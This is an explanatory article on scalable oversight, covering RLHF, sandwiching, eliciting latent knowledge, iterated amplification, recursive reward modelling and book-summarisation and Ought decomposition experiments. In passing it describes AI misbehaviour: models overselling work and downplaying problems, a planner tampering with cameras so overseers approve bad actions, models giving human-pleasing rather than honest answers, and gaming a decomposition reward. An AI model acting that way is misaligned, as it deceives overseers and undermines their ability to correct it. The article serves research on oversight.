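# How far humans can judge the outputs of AI, and how that range can be extended

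## What does it mean to be able to judge an AI's output, and why might safety depend on it?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge well on their own. AI models learn what counts as a good output largely from people's judgements, so a person who cannot tell good outputs from bad ones will teach a model something they did not intend. One cautious response is to train AI only for tasks whose results people can judge, trust it only with those tasks, and look for ways to expand the set. The overseer is whoever judges the outputs, alone or with AI help. A task is evaluable if the overseer can reliably tell good outputs from bad ones, even if they could not have done the task themselves.

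### How a model learns from ratings

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the basic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A person looks at samples of an AI's behaviour and gives feedback, for instance by choosing the better of two answers. A second model, the reward model, learns from this feedback to predict how a person would score any output. During reinforcement learning, the AI produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the AI to produce high-scoring kinds of output more often. The reward model and the AI are trained at the same time, so the person keeps rating new behaviour as it appears. The person does not have to rate every output, which keeps the method practical, and does not have to know how to do the task.

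An AI trained on human ratings learns about quality only through the rater's judgment. Suppose two answers to a medical question both give the wrong dose of a drug, and the rater doesn't know the right one. The rating does nothing to correct the dose, so the error stays. Now suppose one answer gives the right dose hesitantly and the other gives the wrong dose confidently. If the rater prefers confidence, they will choose the wrong answer, and training will make answers like it more common.

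An output's rating can be written as *R* = *V* + *E*, where *R* is the rating, *V* is the output's real quality and *E* is the rater's misjudgement. Reinforcement learning raises *R*, and an increase in *E* raises *R* as much as an equal increase in *V*. Random misjudgements do little harm because they tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings. But the reward model learns the misjudgements that most raters share, because those don't cancel out.

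In 2017, Dario Amodei and colleagues ran into a simple case of human misjudgment while training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for one holding it, so they gave positive feedback for the wrong behaviour. This could happen without the system intending to deceive anyone.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that when AI systems do research and people review it, training on the reviewers' approval removes the errors they notice, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they miss. Similar complaints about current models are easy to find. For example, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that oversell their work and play down problems, mostly on harder tasks.

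In a workshop talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) drew the problem as a graph. As AI progresses, it can take on harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expects RLHF to start failing around the point where AI passes that level.

Human ratings are no longer the only training signal. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) distinguishes three kinds: targets that people supply for each task, evaluators that apply the same human criteria to many outputs, and signals from the model itself, an available reference or observable consequences in an environment. The survey still counts answer keys and test suites as human supervision, because each new task needs a new one. Automatic scoring therefore shifts the judging to whoever wrote the key, and if that person has misunderstood what a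 good output is, the model learns the misunderstanding.

### A weak premise and a strong one

The cautious view has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that developers should not train an AI on human approval where approval does not reliably reflect quality. Bowkis and colleagues hold something close to this about the parts of safety research that people judge badly. Developers could still train the AI on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or improve the judging first.

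The strong form of this view is that people should not use AI at all on tasks whose outputs nobody can judge, however the AI acquired its abilities. This is because even a model trained only on sound ratings can give a bad answer to a question unlike any in its training. If nobody can tell that the answer is bad, people act on it.

Leike sorted tasks into levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks unaided. They can evaluate level-two tasks with the help of an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and so on upwards. Someone in his audience asked why we shouldn't build systems that only output things at level two. Leike agreed that level two would get people very far, though his own plan leaves room for higher levels, where it becomes hard to know when to trust the assistant.

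Chris Olah's proposal of "microscope AI" is also close to the strong form. As Barnes (2021) paraphrases it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')*, researchers would train a model, examine what it has learnt, and use that knowledge to help people do tasks, without ever using the model directly. People would then act only on what they had understood. How much a rule like this would give up, and whether that is too much, depends on how much of AI's output people can judge.

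### A ladder of questions

Barnes begins from the statement that people can only train a model on questions they are able to answer. The first note to the post admits that this is a simplification and goes on to widen it step by step. With an everyday example for each, the steps make a ladder:

1. Questions people can answer. How many chairs stand around the table in this photograph?
2. Questions whose good answers people can recognise, even if they could not easily have produced them. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, and a finished one takes a minute to check.
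3. Questions where people can recognise a good explanation of a good answer. Which of two mortgages costs less over twenty years? The name of a bank settles nothing, but a year-by-year table of payments does.
4. Questions to which nobody yet knows the answer but which an experiment can settle. Which of two fertilisers grows more tomatoes in this garden? Plant two rows and weigh the crop.
5. Whatever else the model has learnt. A publisher's reader with forty years of manuscripts behind her feels sure that a certain novel will still be in print in fifty years. She cannot give a reason that a stranger could check, and no quick trial exists.

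Ordinary reinforcement learning from ratings is enough for the sudoku. The mortgage needs additional methods, because the overseer has to obtain the explanation as well as the answer and be able to trust it. Barnes names three families of such methods: amplification, in which a person hands sub-questions to AI assistants; debate, in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge; and recursive reward modelling, in which AIs that learned from ratings help people rate the next AI.

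Unlike explanations, experiments can answer questions on which no expert has an opinion, but some are slow. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose but would take years to test on a general population. Other experiments are quick enough but too dangerous to run. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, points out that nobody can deploy a superintelligent AI to find out whether it is misaligned.

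The last step exists because language models first train on an enormous quantity of text, before anyone rates their outputs, and pick up regularities that nobody asked about or labelled. Barnes gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI alignment podcast AXRP. Over many physics problems, a model might have learned that reasoning from conservation of energy gives the right answer more often than adding up forces. The only basis for this preference is that the method worked on those problems, and a person who has not seen them cannot confirm that it did.

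### Hard to do, hard to judge

Some tasks, like the sudoku, are hard to do but easy to judge, and most of the hope for supervising capable AI rests on tasks of that kind. One of the two founding assumptions Leike and colleagues make is that, for many tasks people care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike also cites spectator sport as evidence, arguing that there would be no professional athletes if people could not tell who plays well by watching a match.

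The two kinds of difficulty vary independently, as some of the examples that Wei and Leike use make plain:

| | Easy to judge | Hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to do | Counting chairs in a photograph | Proposing a new diet |
| Hard to do | Solving a sudoku | Writing a large code base without subtle bugs |

Some tasks take about as much work to check as to do. Wei gives the example of adding two 900-digit numbers. Leike and colleagues concede that yes-or-no questions also have this problem, because someone who sees only the word "yes" has to work out the answer in order to check it. They add that asking for an explanation usually makes the answer easier to check than to work out.

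How easily an overseer can judge an output also depends on which part of it they are judging. Wei counts a website like Instagram among the easy cases because any layperson can quickly see whether it works. A layperson can see whether photographs load, but not whether the site leaks passwords. Leike's standard example of something people judge badly is a large code base, because they miss subtle bugs. Training a model on ratings therefore rewards it for improving only the aspects of its output that raters can easily see.

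Judging an output does not always require understanding it. Cotra (2021) observes in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, probably makes moves that top players could not even reliably recognise as good. This caused no trouble in training, because the rules of Go determine who has won. Cotra contrasts Go with "fuzzy" tasks, such as giving health advice, for which no simple algorithm can supply an adequate training signal.

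Bowkis and colleagues place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, following a 2024 post by Leike on the blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an output meets them. The usual example is proving a theorem. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree.

Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Anyone can say whether a picture has a bus in it, though nobody can write down exactly what makes it a picture of a bus. Bowkis and colleagues use the label "hard to supervise" only for fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it without supporting evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment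 of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905 exposed the mistake.

Not all crisp tasks are easy to judge. A proof that every specialist accepts is crisp, but it is not evaluable for a layperson who cannot follow it. Whether a task is evaluable depends on who is judging and what help they have, which is why the range of tasks that people can judge can be widened.

The terms for describing how hard work is to check are still rough. *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026) notes that a task can be fuzzy because its goal is unclear or because nobody can easily check whether the work met a clear goal. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* goes further and compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. A reader of that post expects AI to take over tasks much sooner if the only difficulty is that checking them takes a lot of resources. *Can we safely automate alignment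 research* (Carlsmith, 2025) uses a scale instead. Tasks where success means that a number goes up are at the easy end. Normal empirical science comes next, and humanity has a fairly good record of evaluating it. Carlsmith worries most about conceptual research, which has to rely mostly on argument.

These distinctions matter for safety because AI improves faster on some kinds of task than on others. Wei proposes as a law that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly observed in 2025 that AI advances rapidly on verifiable tasks such as mathematics and code, possibly beyond the best experts, while progress on other tasks depends on skills carrying over or on the model imitating people. If they are right, AI will be weakest, or at any rate least dependable, on the tasks where people are also worst at noticing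 its mistakes.

### Testing a method before it is needed

If nobody can judge an AI's outputs, nobody can tell whether a method for helping overseers has worked. Cotra suggested a way around this problem, called sandwiching. The researcher picks a task on which a model is more capable than one group of people and less capable than another. The less capable group then tries to get reliable work out of the model, and the more capable group checks how well they did.

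Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) turned the suggestion into an experimental design in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, and illustrated it with Cotra's example of medical advice. A language model of that time, such as GPT-3, had learned from more medical research than any one clinician has read, but also from debunked studies and the opinions of strangers on social media. A group of people without medical training tries to make the model give only sound advice. They may use any technique, such as questioning the model or comparing its answers for consistency, but they may not consult a clinician or a medical book. They stop when they are convinced that they have succeeded. Clinicians then examine the result and compare it with what the model does under their own careful supervision. The researchers revise the technique and repeat the experiment.

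The test is valuable because the experts stay out of it until the end. Until then, the non-experts are in the position everyone will be in once models surpass all experts, because they have a capable assistant they cannot fully trust and no sure way to check any single decision. The aim is to find a technique that works on the first attempt, without experts to correct it. The experts need not be specialists. In one of their tasks, Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it, so that ordinary readers with enough time could serve as the experts.

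People disagree about how far success in a sandwiching experiment would carry over. One reader of Cotra's post drew a comparison with a business owner who hires a lawyer to draw up a contract. The owner knows what the contract is for and the lawyer knows the law, yet after centuries of practice, an owner who is also a legal expert still tends to get a better contract. The comparison is imperfect, because an overseer can ask a model the same question many times and look for contradictions, while few lawyers would agree to that. Still, it suggests that the problem of overseeing someone with more expertise predates AI and is hard to solve.

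Sandwiching also can't be applied to the tasks where it matters most. Leike notes that it covers only tasks for which trustworthy experts exist, and he prefers to plant a flaw in a real answer and see whether people with AI help can find it. Cotra assumes that techniques which help less capable people match more capable ones in several fields have a good chance of still working when nobody more capable is available, but no sandwiching experiment can confirm this. Bowkis and colleagues recommend this kind of test for fuzzy tasks that experts judge well and others do not. They also propose a variant that uses research problems solved after the model's training data end, so that the known result takes the expert's place.

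### An overseer who knows what the model knows

Paul Christiano, who devised amplification, gave a more ambitious answer to the question of how much help an overseer needs. As Barnes reported it to Filan, the aim is for people to know everything the model "knows", meaning any information it has picked up and can use in producing outputs. The overseer needs to have the same facts as the model, but does not need to follow every step of its computation.

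Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, show what can go wrong without those facts. A model learns to predict what cameras will record, and a planning algorithm looks for actions whose predicted pictures seem good to people. Some of the actions it finds tamper with the cameras so that they show happy humans whatever is happening. The overseer approves these actions because they see only the pictures, even though the model has the information that the pictures will be misleading.

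Barnes gave Filan two reasons why it would be enough for people to be able to get a model to tell them everything it knows. They could catch deception by asking the model whether it was deceiving them or doing something they would object to. They could also use, for their own goals, any knowledge that would help the model pursue its own. The first reason assumes a method of questioning that makes even a deceptive model answer truthfully, and building such a method is the hard part.

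Training a model to answer questions is not enough to make it honest. People can supply the right answers only for questions they are able to judge, and must hope that the model's honesty carries over to the rest. Barnes describes a natural way this could fail, in which the model learns to give the answer a human would give, even when it has the information for a better one. This model and an honest one give the same answers to every question people can check.

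Barnes doubted that so much knowledge is necessary, and hoped it was not, but called it a scary position to face a model that holds a lot of information it is not sharing. The doubt is partly justified, because in the camera case, knowing about the tampering would have been enough to reject the plan. But an overseer who lacks the model's knowledge also does not know which missing fact matters, and it is hard to say how much less than everything would be safe. Even knowing everything the model knows would not prevent every failure, since a robot might walk off a cliff because it has never learnt what a cliff is, and its knowledge would then not include the danger.

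Decomposition splits a question that is too large to judge into smaller ones that a person can judge separately, with or without AI help. In search, AI looks through many possible answers, arguments or flaws for one that a person will recognise as good or decisive on seeing it. A reference manual would give people the knowledge they lack, so that they could judge new cases themselves. AI would write the manual and optimise it to fit known data, and it would include rules of thumb that nobody has an argument for.

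## How does breaking a task into parts widen the range?

Suppose someone who has never read *Pride and Prejudice* has to judge a one-page summary of it. They could spend a couple of days reading the novel, or they could split the job. The novel first appeared in three volumes, so they can ask for a summary of each volume and compare the page with those. They can judge a volume's summary against summaries of its chapters, and a chapter's summary against the chapter itself, which takes perhaps ten minutes to read. The questions about whether each summary is good form a tree, with the question about the whole novel as the root and the small questions that a person can settle by looking at the text as the leaves.

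Bowkis and colleagues describe the same arrangement for tasks that people judge badly. People check the easier subtasks, and their verdicts contribute to a verdict on the main task. For this to work, somebody has to find subtasks that a person can judge without seeing the rest, and small mistakes on the subtasks must not make the verdict on the main task wrong.

### Iterated amplification

*Pride and Prejudice* has only 61 chapters, but the tree for a hard question could have millions of leaves, so AI has to answer most of them. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way to train a model for this when nobody can supply correct answers to the hard questions. They call the person H and the model X, and write Amplify(X) for H working with several copies of X. Training goes like this:

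1. H receives a question, such as whether the page is a good summary of the novel, and thinks of a sub-question that would help, such as what happens in the first volume.
2. A copy of X answers the sub-question. H reads the answer and asks another, up to a fixed number.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X trains on many such questions and combined answers, until it can produce alone roughly what H produced with help.
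5. H starts again, with the improved X as the assistant.

At first, X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions that need no help, such as whether one sentence about a chapter is true. X learns to imitate those answers. H can then judge a whole chapter summary by asking X about its sentences, and X learns to do that too. At every stage, H with X's help does a little better than X alone, so X has something to learn from.

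If H asks three sub-questions each time, the first useful model stands in for one person. The next stands in for four people, a person and three assistants, and the ones after that for 13, 40 and 121. The imaginary team grows exponentially, although H does about the same amount of work in each round.

Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero improve in a similar loop. They search through possible moves to find a better one than their first choice, then learn to predict what the search would have found. But amplification has no outside measure of success like the rules of a game, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on which sub-questions H asks and how H combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Copies of X could estimate costs, forecast passenger numbers and look for risks. H still has to weigh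 a longer walk for some passengers against a cheaper system, and X is supposed to learn that value judgement along with the facts. Training on how real transit systems turn out would instead mean waiting ten years for each result.

H's time is scarce, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict which sub-questions H would ask and how H would combine the answers. This model takes H's place in producing most of the training data.

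X learns only from questions and final answers, so once trained it does not work through the tree and may reach those answers by a completely different route. This makes it faster, because solving the parts separately is often much less efficient than treating a problem as a whole. But it also means H has approved the steps of a procedure that X may not follow. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version with a safeguard, in which H and X together also inspect X as its training target changes.

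### A person consulting copies of themselves

This training approximates an ideal called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". *AGISF Week 4*, a summary of part of a course on AI safety, defines it as a person who can consult simulations of themselves when answering questions. Each simulation can consult further simulations, without limit. Christiano proposed HCH as a way to specify a person's considered judgement, meaning what they would conclude if they could think about a question for much longer than anyone can.

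HCH appeals to safety researchers because of a trade-off described in the course summary. A model that maximises a reward can become more capable than people, but it may maximise something its designers did not intend. A model that imitates people is less likely to do this, but it can do no more than people can. HCH would allow a model to imitate people and still surpass any one of them. For this to be safe and useful, the model's aims must stay good both when H works with copies of it and when a new model learns from the result. At least some people must also be able to keep splitting questions, however hard they get.

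The course summary illustrates that last condition with a question from theoretical physics, about what a field theory looks like when supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Someone who knows no physics could not answer it in fifteen minutes. Suppose that person has a hundred assistants, and each assistant has a hundred more, all with fifteen minutes and an average person's knowledge. That makes 10,101 people and about 2,500 hours of work, which is more than a physicist does in a year. It is not clear that this work could replace a physicist's year, since none of these people learns much physics. The course summary leaves the question open, but suggests that there may be a threshold of ability above which the method can solve anything and below which it cannot.

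### Splitting the judging instead of the work

Recursive reward modelling divides only the work of judging outputs. Each model helps people rate the next. As Leike and colleagues describe it, the helper never has to do the harder task that the next model is learning. The helper might summarise a long output, look up relevant facts or solve a small problem that the overseer has split off.

For the novel, a model writes the one-page summary using whatever method works best. One helper lists the main events of each volume, another checks the summary's claims against the text, and a third names the characters the summary leaves out. The overseer reads their reports and rates the summary, and the writer learns from the rating. Under amplification, the model would learn to reproduce a verdict or summary that H had assembled from parts, so H would need to know how to assemble a good one. With ratings,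 the writer can produce a better summary than anyone would have assembled, and the overseer only has to recognise it.

Leike and colleagues give the example of training a model to write a fantasy novel while helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. Reviewing a novel splits fairly naturally into tasks like these, though it is hard to see how separate writers could produce a good novel in parts.

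However, the list of things to check has to be complete. If no helper checks whether the summary captures the novel's irony, training may make summaries better or worse at capturing it. Leike and colleagues suggest that one model could propose the list and another could look for omissions, which helps only if the second model finds what the first missed. The helpers report on every part of the tree, while in a debate the two AIs and the judge follow a single path down it.

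### How errors add up

Suppose that every question splits into three, through four levels. The tree then has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 leaves. If each leaf answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. The tree also has 40 places where someone combines three answers into one. If each of those steps fails 1% of the time too, the chance that every step is right falls to 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%. To raise that chance to 99%, each step could fail only about once in 12,000 times.

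That calculation assumes that any mistake invalidates the result, which is right for a chain of deductions but too strict for many other tasks. If one of the 61 chapter summaries gives the wrong day for a ball, the verdict on the page probably won't change, though it might if a summary invents a proposal of marriage.

If three copies of a model answer each yes-or-no leaf question and the majority wins, a leaf goes wrong only when at least two copies are wrong, which happens about 0.03% of the time. The chance that all 81 leaves are right rises from 44% to about 98%, with three times the computation. These figures assume that the copies make their mistakes independently. If half of each copy's mistakes are shared by all three, the chance rises only to about 66%, and adding more copies hardly improves it. Copies of one model have the same training, so shared mistakes are likely.

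Checking an answer in a different way can catch some of the mistakes that repetition misses. Christiano and colleagues built such checks into a procedure for finding the shortest route through a network of one-way links. To find the first step from a starting point to a destination, the procedure gets one candidate from the model and another either from the model or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It rejects any candidate that has no direct link from the start. If both survive, it asks how far each is from the destination and keeps the closer one. A bad suggestion therefore has to beat an alternative before it can affect the level above. When the answers are inconsistent, the procedure can return a question mark instead of a guess.

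Leike and colleagues list as an open question whether a helper's mistakes lead to larger mistakes in the model it helps to train. They suggest using several models at once and training models to look for such mistakes and counteract them.

### Puzzles, novels and film reviews

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five puzzles. In one, the model is given a table showing where a shuffle moves each of 64 items, and must work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the shuffle. Forty shuffles are the same as twenty followed by twenty more, so the question can be split into smaller ones, and the answers to the smallest can be read directly from the table. The other puzzles involved tracing variables through a list of definitions, adding up values that match a pattern, and finding routes or labels in networks.

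The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, although it never saw correct answers to the hard questions and needed about twice as much computation per question. Learning how to split the questions took 6,000 to 24,000 requests to the expert, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training used tens of millions of correct answers. In the shuffling puzzle, accuracy fell slightly with each level of the tree, because a correct answer to a harder question depends on several correct answers from the level below.

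The "expert" in these experiments was a short computer program, and the researchers chose puzzles they already knew how to split. They say the results don't show whether people can split interesting real tasks. The experiments do show that the training loop can work without becoming unstable, which was not obvious because the model learns from its own earlier answers.

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried decomposition on a task much closer to real work. They trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed procedure cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised every passage, then summarised groups of ten to thirteen of those summaries, and repeated this until one summary was left, usually three levels above the text. Paid raters wrote example summaries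 and chose the better of two at each level. A rater needed over 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarise it, more than fifty times as long as one of the small tasks took.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too new to be in the model's training data. Two people read each book, summarised it themselves and rated the model's summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and over 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes got the same scores, but the model's summaries were much worse on average and tended to read like lists of events.

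The summaries of whole books also scored lower than the model's work on any single level of the tree, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors building up from level to level. These errors were hard to prevent because, above the lowest level, raters compared a summary only with the summaries it was based on, not with the book. A higher summary that repeated a mistake from a lower one therefore looked accurate. Raters also agreed with each other less when the lower summaries were incoherent, so the training signal got worse towards the top. A model trained only on the first section of the tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and further training on the whole tree made the largest model worse, for reasons Wu and colleagues could not explain.

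The researchers would have preferred to let raters consult the book, with the lower summaries as an aid. One obstacle was that GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, roughly 1,500 words. Newer models can take in a whole novel, so they no longer need the tree of summaries to write the final one. A person judging the final summary still needs the tree, unless they can spend 12 hours reading the book. The tree lets them trace an isolated fact in the final summary back to the original passage, but they can't trace something the summary leaves out.

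The non-profit Ought ran trials in which people took the place of the AI. In an early series of seven one-hour online sessions, each with seven to ten participants, people recursively split questions into smaller ones (Ought, 2018). The sessions involved about 50 hours of work in total. Ought called them exploratory and did not offer them as substantial evidence for or against the idea.

Ought (2020) then tested whether people who each see only a fragment of an argument can judge it together. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert supported the claim with smaller claims, and those with quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who had not read the review each saw a single step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the argument passed only if every step passed.

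The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgements. Ought compared the full trees with a simpler version, in which quotations supported the main claim directly, and with the bare claim:

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step each of a full tree | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

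The tree seems to help, but these figures overstate how much. Ought chose the passing marks after seeing the data, separately for each row, to keep false acceptances low. With two other settings, the accuracy for full trees fell to 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought could not show that full trees did better than quotations alone. At best, the experiment shows that people who see only fragments can sometimes spot a bad argument.

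Under a different setting, Ought found nine false claims that judges had accepted. In eight of them, the judges had overlooked that some key evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. The reviewer was actually pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the reviewer was glad because of its politics. The opposing expert could not point out this gap, because they could respond only with quotations.

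### Letting a model choose the parts

Wu and colleagues divided every book in the same way, regardless of content. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of methods that split problems for language models, finds that splits designed by people suit tasks with a well-known process. One system, for instance, writes software in fixed stages of design, coding, completion, review and testing. A fixed split makes the result more predictable and lets designers add steps that address a model's known weaknesses, but it cannot adapt to the particular input. For example, dividing by chapter suits *Pride and Prejudice* better than a novel that tells its story out of order.

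A model could learn to choose the parts instead. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, presented at a machine learning workshop in 2025, sets out a plan to train one model to split a hard task into subtasks that a weaker model or a person can judge reliably. The first model would learn by reinforcement learning, earning a reward when the combined answer to the whole task was correct. The project reports no results. Its central questions are whether good behaviour on the parts ensures good behaviour on the whole, and whether the model would find ways to cheat the reward.

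Cheating would be easy to miss here. A model that has already worked out the answer could ask questions that lead the weaker model to the right conclusion without it judging anything. The reward also requires someone to know the correct answer to the whole task, so the model could train only on tasks that people can already score, and would have to transfer the skill to tasks they can't score.

For tasks that do not split easily, *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes keeping the task whole and dividing the judging by expertise. An expert who cannot say which answer is right may still be able to rule one out. A heart specialist, for example, might be sure that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. The specialist sees the whole case, so no context is lost, but each judgement provides little information, since ruling out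 one of ten possible diagnoses leaves nine.

Wu and colleagues wrote in 2021 that nobody had determined which kinds of task can be split usefully. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) still calls this an open question and adds that decomposition can fail when subtasks are underspecified or lose their context.

### Do real problems come apart?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth thinks that decomposition is the wrong basis for supervising advanced AI. He accepts that some problems split well, and gives assembly lines and competitive markets as good ways to divide up production. But he argues that good divisions are hard to find, and that people mostly rely on ones somebody found long ago. To align AI by decomposition, people would have to split the main problem and all of its sub-problems. If even one sub-problem can't be split without missing a crucial consideration,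 that could ruin the result.

Wentworth's main evidence is how badly large organisations work, even when the people in them mean well. Christiano and colleagues draw the opposite lesson, because organisations often achieve far more than individuals do. They add that copies of a model should be easier to coordinate than people, since the copies have no careers to protect and no conflicting preferences. The copies can also work one after another on a task that can't be done in parallel. They don't have to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one.

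Much of this dispute depends on why organisations fail. If the main cause is that people want different things, copies of one model might avoid it. Wentworth thinks the main cause is the difficulty of passing on information, and reports that startups of about twenty people with a common goal had plenty of coordination problems. Someone else in the discussion described a shared house whose members spent hours each week in the early pandemic negotiating what each could do. Most of the negotiating stopped once they agreed that everyone would pay the house a fee for the infection risk they took. The members had trusted each other from the start, but had lacked an easy way to learn how much an outing mattered to one person and how much the risk mattered to the others. Copies of a model would have the same difficulty if each were given only part of a problem.

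Wentworth also worries about which answers reach the top of a large tree. Someone far down might ignore their question and send up an urgent and persuasive message for whoever asked the original question. If people pass on what persuades them, the messages that reach the top will be the most persuasive of a huge number, whether or not they are true, even if nobody intends this. Testing some answers by experiment would reduce the problem, but only for questions that an experiment can settle.

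Breaking a task into parts helps people oversee it only if each part is small enough to judge and still means something to the person judging it. With enough people, any problem a computer can solve could be split so that each person does the work of a single transistor. But none of them would know what the program was doing, so they could not oversee it.

The experiments contain clear cases of the failure Wentworth predicts. Wu and colleagues' model was given a passage of *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for the heroine's hand. Without the rest of the chapter, it summarised an invitation to dance as a proposal of marriage. In Ought's trial, judges saw a false claim that a film was about high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the activists were called "kids" and "brats". The quotations sounded convincing to judges who could not see the part of the review that mentions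 a college graduate.

Some of these failures have simple remedies. Ought limited quotations to 200 characters, and found that 300 would sometimes have been enough to clear up a misunderstanding. In other cases, the necessary context was scattered over a whole review. Wu and colleagues gave the model its summaries of earlier passages along with each new passage. This helped, but not with details that become important only later. Early in *Pride and Prejudice*, an officer named Wickham says that Mr Darcy cheated him out of a living. A faithful summary of that chapter would include his story, which a letter from Darcy shows to be false many chapters later.

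A person using amplification has an advantage over a fixed procedure because they can choose new questions after seeing earlier answers. Once they learn about the letter, they can go back and ask what Wickham said. Information that never made it into a summary is harder to recover. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through details too minor for any chapter summary to mention. An overseer could ask how Elizabeth Bennet feels about Darcy in every chapter and put the answers in order, but they would first have to suspect that her feelings matter.

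When the parts of a problem have clear boundaries, people can do useful work without understanding the whole. *solving math problems by relay* discusses a trial in which people took short turns at a problem and handed it on. One participant recalled a problem that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, which someone could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest. Mathematicians and programmers already know many such boundaries. Wentworth's objection is strongest where nobody has found them yet, as in much of the research on how to make AI safe.

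The experiments also provide better evidence about long tasks than about deep ones. Any careful reader can judge a summary of one page of a novel, and a summary of the whole novel is hard to judge mainly because the novel is long. A question in theoretical physics might be hard even in its smallest parts. *AGISF Week 4* mentions a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat a large crowd of amateurs who played together over the internet with guidance from strong players. This is weak evidence against decomposition, because the crowd voted on moves and did not divide the analysis into parts that each player could check. But it suggests that many people with a little skill cannot easily replace one highly skilled person.

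## How does using AI to search for answers and flaws widen the range?

The amateurs who lost to Kasparov could not find moves as good as his, but any of them could have recognised a checkmate. Using AI to search relies on this difference between finding something and recognising it, whether the AI is looking for an answer, such as a finished sudoku, or for a flaw in an existing answer.

### Answers that are easy to check once found

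Complexity theory, the study of how much work problems take a computer, makes this idea precise. It sorts yes-or-no questions by how fast the work grows as the question gets longer. The work grows polynomially if it stays below some fixed power of the length, such as *n*³ steps for a question of *n* symbols. It grows exponentially if each extra symbol multiplies it, as with 2ⁿ steps. For a question of 100 symbols, *n*³ is a million steps, which a computer can do in a moment, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰ steps, which is too many to carry out.

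The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains the questions where every "yes" has some evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this sudoku have a solution?" is in NP if the grid can be any size, because a finished grid is the evidence. Everything in P is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains questions outside P, whose answers are easy to check but hard to find, but nobody has proved this.

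*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) compares the two classes to two ways of training a model. It treats the human judge as a polynomial-time procedure, H. If H answers questions and a model imitates the answers, the model can learn to answer questions in P. If the model proposes answers and H only judges them, a model with enough capacity can learn to answer questions in NP.

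For problems in NP, easily checked evidence is guaranteed only when the answer is "yes". If AI looks for a solution to a sudoku and finds none, the overseer can't tell whether the puzzle has no solution or the AI missed it. Similarly, breaking into a program demonstrates that it has a security hole, but there is usually no such demonstration that a program has none.

### Is checking easier than doing?

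Much of the optimism about overseeing AI rests on the slogan that verification is easier than generation. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, for example, Leike proposes that AI produce most alignment research while people focus on evaluating it, which he claims is much easier.

John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that checking an answer seems easier than producing one because people think of problems in NP, whose answers are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Writing one is easy, since a program that prints "hello" and ends is enough, but no method can determine for every program whether it stops.

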